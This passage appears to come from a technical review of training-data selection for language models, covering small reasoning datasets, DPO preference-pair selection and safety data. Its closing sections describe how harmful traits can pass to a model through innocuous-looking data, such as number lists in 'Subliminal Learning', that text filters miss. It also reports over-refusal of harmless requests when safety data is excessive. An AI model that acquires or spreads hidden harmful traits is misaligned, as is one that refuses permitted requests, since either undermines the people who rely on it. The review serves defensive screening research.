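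For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models, neither larger than the one being trained, could already answer. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 examples, sampling across 50 subject areas and favouring long reasoning. Training on this set, called s1K, took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

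The table compares a model trained on s1K with models trained on a random 1,000 examples and on the full pool, and with two other models of the same size. AIME 2024 is a US school competition with 30 problems, MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
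| None (starting model) | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Random from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| s1K | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Full pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| Bespoke 32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On MATH500, training on the 1,000 random examples produced about three quarters of s1K's gain. On AIME, s1K beat the random set by 13.3 points, but that is a difference of four problems, and the paper tested only one random set. The model trained on the full pool solved one more AIME problem than the s1K model, but its training took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for s1K.

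By contrast, the models in the last two rows trained on far more examples and did much better on AIME. But their examples came from stronger or different teachers, so the number of examples may not be the reason. MATH500 is little use for comparing these datasets, because even a thousand random examples bring the model above 90%.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that their examples only activated this ability. Their data supports this, since only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K reach a correct answer. The model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than the mathematics in the examples.

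In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples. It scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, and averaged 72.8% over ten tests. The same starting model averaged 58.3% after training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an early open reasoning dataset, and 32.3% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath. The NuminaMath score is well below the 49.9% that the model scored with no extra training, so a large set of unsuitable examples can make a model much worse.

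The dataset's size, 817 examples, doesn't reflect most of the work of building it. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several models to discard the ones that were too easy. They then studied solutions from people and from other models to decide what makes a solution good. A developer without a similar pool of problems and similar models couldn't easily produce an equally good set of 817.

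### What had the base models already seen?

Qwen2.5 32B Instruct had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the examples in s1 and LIMO had to change only how an existing assistant approaches hard problems. LIMA, by contrast, had to teach the whole format of a conversation with its 1,000 examples, because it started from a base model.

Pretraining made a large difference too. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5 32B Chat on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Qwen2.5's pretraining included more and better mathematics and code. The models' earlier instruction tuning may also have differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

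Model size also seems to matter. Bespoke 32B, from the s1 table, was trained on the 17,000 examples in Bespoke-Stratos and scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 14.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same set, slightly lower than the 15.0% that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored without it.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included the test problems. AIME 2024 took place several months before Qwen2.5 was released, and its problems are available online. Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by adding recent Chinese examinations to their tests, and their model beat the one it was fine-tuned from on all of them. Some of those examinations also predate Qwen2.5's release, so they may have been in the pretraining data too.

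A dataset of 800 examples can therefore be enough for one model and useless for another. Papers that report a very small dataset should name the starting model as prominently as the dataset size, because the result depends on both.

### Where more examples still help

Guha and colleagues wanted to build the best open dataset for teaching smaller models to reason. They compared ways of choosing questions, teachers and answers in more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples. With each recipe they tested, scores generally rose as the set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. They made more passes over smaller sets, from 5 for the largest to 13 for the smallest, so small sets were at less of a disadvantage than in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests.

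They then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The table shows four generations of datasets for 7-billion-parameter models, including the team's starting point. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
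| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Dataset size and recipe change together here. The last step adds only a fifth more examples but raises every score by 7 to 15 points, so a better recipe must account for much of that gain.

The 1.2 million examples also cover only about 75,000 questions, because Guha and colleagues had the teacher answer each question 16 times. Several answers to one question often helped as much as new questions did. Filtering out wrong answers brought no clear benefit, which fits the finding that s1K worked even though nearly half its solutions were wrong.

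At this scale, choosing questions that another language model rated as hard, or answered at length, still beat random choice by about 4 to 6 points in mathematics and programming. Hard examples did badly in Pandia and colleagues' tests, where a high score could come from a faulty answer or an unusual example. Here a strong teacher wrote new answers to all the chosen questions, so a bad original answer couldn't by itself make a question rank high.

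In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of subjects. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on between 1,000 and 500,000 examples of reasoning. Performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even when they chose the examples at random. Choosing difficult questions and varied ways of reasoning gave better results than random selection of the same number of examples.

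But adding more data of the same quality doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared 1,000 and 15,000 examples from the same source, and the larger set did about 15% worse on average. With the best settings for each, the smaller set scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 and the larger one 66.7%, but that is a difference of only three problems and could easily be due to chance.

The newest evidence comes from agents, models that use a computer to complete long tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B on 100,000 records of such tasks, which raised its average over seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. A rival model trained on 264,000 examples averaged 40.9%, so a better choice of tasks outweighed having more than twice as many. In trials with 10,000 examples, mixing the best four sources worked about as well as mixing the best two,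 and better than using only one. At the largest sizes, repeating the top few sources helped less and less, and the team had to add new ones.

### How many examples does each goal need?

Teaching a model a new format takes the fewest examples. Thirty dialogues were enough to improve LIMA's conversations, and about a hundred examples removed most formatting mistakes in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues also found that as few as six examples could determine whether the model could write text with a complicated structure. For this goal, checking that the dataset includes every wanted format is more useful than adding more examples of common ones.

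The number of examples needed to teach one skill depends on how much of that skill the model already has. About a thousand examples made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model much better at competition mathematics, while smaller models still gained from hundreds of thousands. A developer can test whether more data would help by training on a quarter, a half and all of the available examples. If the last doubling barely changes the score, more data of the same kind probably won't help. Good results from a short prompt also suggest that a small set may be enough.

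Broad competence takes much more data, because examples of one skill often do little to improve another. If a general assistant needs a hundred skills and each takes 5,000 to 10,000 examples, the total is between half a million and a million. This estimate is rough because skills overlap, but it is close to current practice. The training mixture for Tülu 3 contains 939,000 examples, and DeepSeek used 800,000 for its distilled reasoning models. The OpenThoughts3 model, trained on 1.2 million examples, beat Nvidia's Nemotron Nano by 2.1 points on average, although Nemotron Nano was trained on 3.9 million examples and also used reinforcement learning.

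These totals show how much data developers use, which may be more than they need. Llama 3.1 8B did better in tests with an AI judge when trained on 50,000 examples selected by MIG than when trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture, but it did much worse in mathematics. A general model can therefore do well in chat tests even when its training set is too small for mathematics.

A small dataset makes the least sense for teaching new knowledge, because every fact has to appear in the data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They either trained the model on the events and the direct questions or put the relevant event in the prompt. They tested both methods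 on the base model and on one already trained in two-step reasoning with about 2,700 older examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct and two-step questions.

| Model | No new facts | Trained on the events | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| After reasoning practice | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning taught the model new facts, which a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis would rule out, but it was less effective at teaching the model to use them. The direct questions were part of the training data, so those scores mostly measure memory. Even the model with reasoning practice got only 55% of the two-step questions right, and it sometimes invented details of the events. Putting the event in the prompt raised this to 71%, although the experiment assumed that someone had already found the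 right event. Where a system can look facts up reliably, a developer can leave most of them out of the fine-tuning set and use the examples to train the model to apply them.

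## Can preference and safety data be selected the same way?

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model one response to imitate for each prompt. Preference data includes two responses per prompt, a chosen one that a person or another model judged better and a rejected one. A score for a pair therefore has to reflect both how good the responses are and how they compare.

### Learning from pairs

Most studies of preference selection use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from a fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. For each pair, it computes the implicit reward margin

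m = β [ log p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected) ],

where p is a response's probability under the model, p_ref is its probability under the reference, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowers that of the rejected one by 4, the margin becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The margin would also be 1 if the chosen response's log probability fell by 5 and the rejected one's fell by 15. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) links such joint declines to pairs whose responses are very similar.

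The gradient of the loss on a pair is

−β σ(−m) [ gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected) ].

The weight σ(−m) is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.73 at −1. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label, including pairs whose label is wrong.

The chosen response in a preference pair matters more than the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) changed the quality of one response at a time. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. They also show theoretically that, in the special case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best possible model under DPO reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses, which is also the aim of supervised fine-tuning. Quality rules for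 instruction data should therefore also apply to the chosen responses.

The rejected response still has some effect. The experiment in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used 200 responses per prompt, each scored by a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). Results were best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, rather than the lowest of all. Choosing it this way raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct by about 3 points, to 48.2%.

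### Sampling without comparing the responses

Khera and colleagues' Information Sampling doesn't use the comparison at all. They tested it with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The distribution it fits to the examples' vectors, x, is a mixture of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, N₁ and N₂:

l(x) = log[ πN₁(x) + (1 − π)N₂(x) ]

Here π is the first distribution's share. Khera and colleagues chose two distributions because the data contain good and bad responses. But the fit doesn't use the good and bad labels, so the two distributions could just as well separate long texts from short ones.

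The method then rescales l by its minimum and maximum, sets p = e^l, and ranks each example by how much the total entropy, −Σ p log p, changes when it is removed. If the rescaled l runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, p runs from 1 to 2.72 and isn't a probability. An example's contribution to the total then runs from 0 for the least typical example to −2.72 for the most typical. The published description could mean ranking by the signed contribution, which would keep unusual examples, or by its absolute size, which would keep typical ones.

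Khera and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the datasets' own. With 10% of UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, Information Sampling had a win rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.1% for random selection. With 10% of OpenAssistant, the win rates were 21.7% and 15.2%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Information Sampling reached 84.9% using 3.5% of the data, compared with 78.7% for a random 10%, but a simpler rule that selects for diversity reached 84.4%, also using 3.5%.

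### Wrong labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in common preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, which is the error rate of random labeling. Errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, so they don't average out across the dataset.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Several used a committee of six reward models to find pairs in which the rejected response looked better, then removed those pairs or swapped their labels. Others used scores from instruction tuning. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave Llama 3 8B's answers after DPO.

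| Treatment | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Select by IFD of the chosen response | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
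| Select for InsTag diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Swapping labels did worse, probably because many disputed pairs are close calls, so a swap replaces one uncertain label with another. IFD, which measures how little a question helps a model predict the answer, did worse than no cleaning on all four datasets, while InsTag's diversity rule helped on three. How well a selection method works for instruction tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well it works for preference data.

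The detailed results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are hard to believe. Removing the pairs that all six models dispute cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing all the pairs that most of them dispute, which include those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. Variation between training runs may account for much of this. The comparison also has no random subsets of equal size, and reward models both selected the data and scored the results.

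### Large margins or small ones?

A reward model can also measure how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping pairs where this margin is large, because a labeller's mistake is less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one.

They compared two kinds of margin. An external margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. To get implicit margins, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and computed m for the whole pool, leaving out β. The two margins were only weakly correlated, so their method, BeeS, combines them. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, then computes

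P = P₁P₂ / [ P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) ].

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, while two probabilities of 0.7 combine to 0.84. A pair on which both sources mildly agree therefore ranks above one on which they conflict.

The table shows win rates, judged by GPT-4, after training Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. A negative margin means the scorer rated the rejected response higher. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

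| Pairs used | TL;DR | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

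Each margin alone did worse than random selection on one dataset, while BeeS did well on all three. Deng and colleagues also used BeeS to choose 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the pool, for Llama 3 8B models. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat random selection by 4.9 to 10.1 points after a correction for answer length. Deng and colleagues report a lead of around 4 points over the full dataset, which holds for raw win rates, but with the length correction the lead was 1.4 to 4.1 points.

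Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, reasoning that DPO gives these pairs a larger gradient weight. But the weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, and that margin starts at 0 for every pair. They computed their margins with a different model, already trained with DPO. Their ranking also puts pairs with negative margins first, and those with strongly negative margins gave the worst results in the table above.

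Still, their selection beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 with all four datasets they tried. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so leads this small could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for reward models trained on the selected pairs, which were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate.

The choice of scorer may explain part of the conflict. Deng and colleagues trained their small scorer only on the pool, so a negative margin probably marks a label that contradicts the pool's general pattern. Qi and colleagues used a stronger model trained on other data, and a negative margin there may sometimes mark a preference missing from that model's training data. Since nobody has tested this explanation, large margins are the safer choice because they have produced larger measured gains and there is reason to expect fewer wrong labels among them.

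### Pairs that are too hard for the model

A pair can have a correct label and still be unhelpful. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models learned to rank preference pairs in much the same order whichever data they trained on. Some pairs therefore seem to be consistently harder than others. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the pool in half, train one model with DPO on each half, and measure its loss on the other half.
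2. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses and train on them from easy to hard.

Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO. The order of the pairs made little difference, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. The selection takes a lot of compute, since training six models on half the pool each takes as much as training three on all of it.

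Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are too hard for the model, not mislabelled. They swapped the labels of the hardest 40% and saw no improvement. This is weak evidence, because swapping them all can help only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the swap would raise the error rate to 70%. Their test of model size is more persuasive. On a carefully prepared set of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

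Discarding hard pairs may waste good responses. Pang and colleagues used DPO only on pairs whose ratings differed by at least 0.5, then applied supervised fine-tuning to the chosen responses in the remaining 7,387 pairs. This did better than DPO on three chat benchmarks scored by AI judges. The result makes sense if close ratings don't reliably show which response is better, but both responses are good enough to imitate.

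### Influence for pairs

Gradient similarity applies directly to DPO, because a preference pair has a gradient like any other example. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the inner product between each pair's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into three groups and continued training on each group.

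Training on the lowest-scoring group made the model worse at ranking unseen pairs. The highest-scoring group helped at first, but the loss on unseen pairs later rose. Only the middle group gave steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the validation labels are subjective, so training on the pairs that match them best leads the model to fit the labels' quirks.

Computing these scores for a 1-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that don't require gradients for individual pairs. Computing these took 5 minutes, not counting the time to train the models. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set, much as in Jain and colleagues' Train on Validation. The method keeps pairs in the middle range on both quantities.

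Llama 3.1 8B trained on the selected 64% of pairs beat its starting model in 86.6% of comparisons, averaged over four tests, compared with 75.0% when trained on a random 64% and 77.8% when trained on all the pairs. The corresponding figures for Qwen3 8B were 68.7%, 61.6% and 61.8%. The selected pairs differed between models, especially between model families, which supports selecting pairs separately for each model. The discarded pairs weren't all harmful, since Llama trained only on those still beat its starting model in 64% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts.

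### Choosing pairs during training

Developers can also generate new responses as the model trains and choose which ones to send for labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest implicit margins, positive or negative. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

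The method did prevent some failures. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge, with a standard deviation of 15.9. The large deviation means a few runs lost much of their accuracy while others were fine. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. Win rates didn't reveal the problem, because some models trained with a weak judge won over 70% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

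*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports better results for methods that select response pairs with a clear quality gap. Earlier methods that select the best responses did worse than random selection, because two excellent responses offer little contrast. Results also depend on how the data is used. The DeltaQwen method was among the best for DPO but did much worse than random selection for training reward models.

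### How many refusals are enough?

Safety data are mostly requests that a model should refuse, paired with suitable refusals. LIMA's 13 safety examples were too few to make it reliably safe. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added up to 2,000 to ordinary instruction data. A few hundred, about 3% of the mixture, made LLaMA models much safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

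A developer therefore has to test for both kinds of error while increasing the number of refusals. Adding examples of helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones should also help, because they teach the model to tell the two apart.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, offer a reason why so few examples can work. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the relevant knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and a few ways to do it. Their evidence is that freezing 7.5% of the model's components during later fine-tuning preserved much of its safety, which suggests that refusal depends on a small part of the network. This result doesn't show how many examples are needed to train that part.

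Variety may matter as much as number. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an equation for how fine-tuning changes a model's probability of giving an acceptable response. One term, the rebound force, tends to reverse earlier training. In the simplest case, it is

−q Σ aᵢ² + (1 − q) Σ bᵢ²,

where q is the probability of an acceptable response, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of token i in acceptable and unacceptable responses.

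Suppose q is 0.9 and unacceptable responses have ten equally likely opening tokens. The force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89 if every refusal opens with the same token, but only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08 if refusals also have ten equally likely openings. Repetitive refusals should therefore be easier to undo. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied data fit this prediction. The equation holds only for small steps and assumes that examples keep affecting one another in roughly the same way throughout training.

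### When useful data weaken refusals

Selecting for capability can reduce safety in two ways. The first is by excluding safety data. If the query set contains only mathematics problems, refusals will get low scores, and few will be selected when only 5% of the data is kept. A developer can avoid this by reserving part of that 5% for safety examples and choosing them separately.

Even harmless examples that remain can also erode the model's earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues' equation has a second term, the driving force, which in the simplest case is Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of token i in the new training data. Ordinary instruction data consist almost entirely of responses that comply. This term is negative where their wording is closer to compliance with a harmful request than to a refusal. Huang and colleagues also found that models regained safety faster when retrained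 on safety data than they had first acquired it, so a later round of safety training may be shorter.

The risk varies between examples, and gradient similarity can help find the worst ones. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?*, compared harmless examples with known harmful ones by their gradients and hidden states. Training on the harmless examples most similar to the harmful ones weakened refusals far more than training on random ones. A filter that reads only the text would pass all of these examples because nothing in them is objectionable, but a developer can use the similarity scores to set them aside for review before training. However, the gradient-based rankings can change with the wording or length of the reference examples.

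### Screening with persona vectors

Fine-tuning can change traits other than refusal. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied some of these, including malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They had a model answer questions with instructions to show a trait and with instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average hidden states in the two cases is the trait's persona vector, v.

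To screen a training example, they compared its response with the one the model would give to the same prompt:

shift = (h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · v / |v|,

where h is the average hidden state over a response. If the training response measures 3.0 along the vector and the model's own measures 1.2, the shift is 1.8, and training should strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer. It also makes the score an estimate of change, which the hidden-state similarity in RDS+ is not.

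The average shift over a dataset predicted fairly well how much the trait would change after fine-tuning. In real chat data, fine-tuning on high-scoring examples strengthened the traits even after an AI judge had removed the examples that openly displayed them. This is direct evidence that a model-based score can catch examples that a text filter misses. However, the experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and generating a new response for every prompt takes much more compute than a single forward pass.

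### Traits in unrelated data

Text filters face a harder problem when the training text has no visible connection to the trait it teaches. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies also passed through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

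The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. The lists must therefore carry patterns specific to one model's parameters, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. A stricter text filter is unlikely to find such patterns.

A score from the model being trained is more likely to detect the effect in principle, because the effect depends on that model's parameters. But each list probably shifts the model only slightly, so an average over the whole dataset should reveal more than a score for each example. Persona vectors and gradient screens also require someone to name the trait in advance, and few developers would think to check for a preference for owls. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each example, so that developers can avoid data from a model that has the same base model as the one being trained and may have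 acquired unwanted traits.
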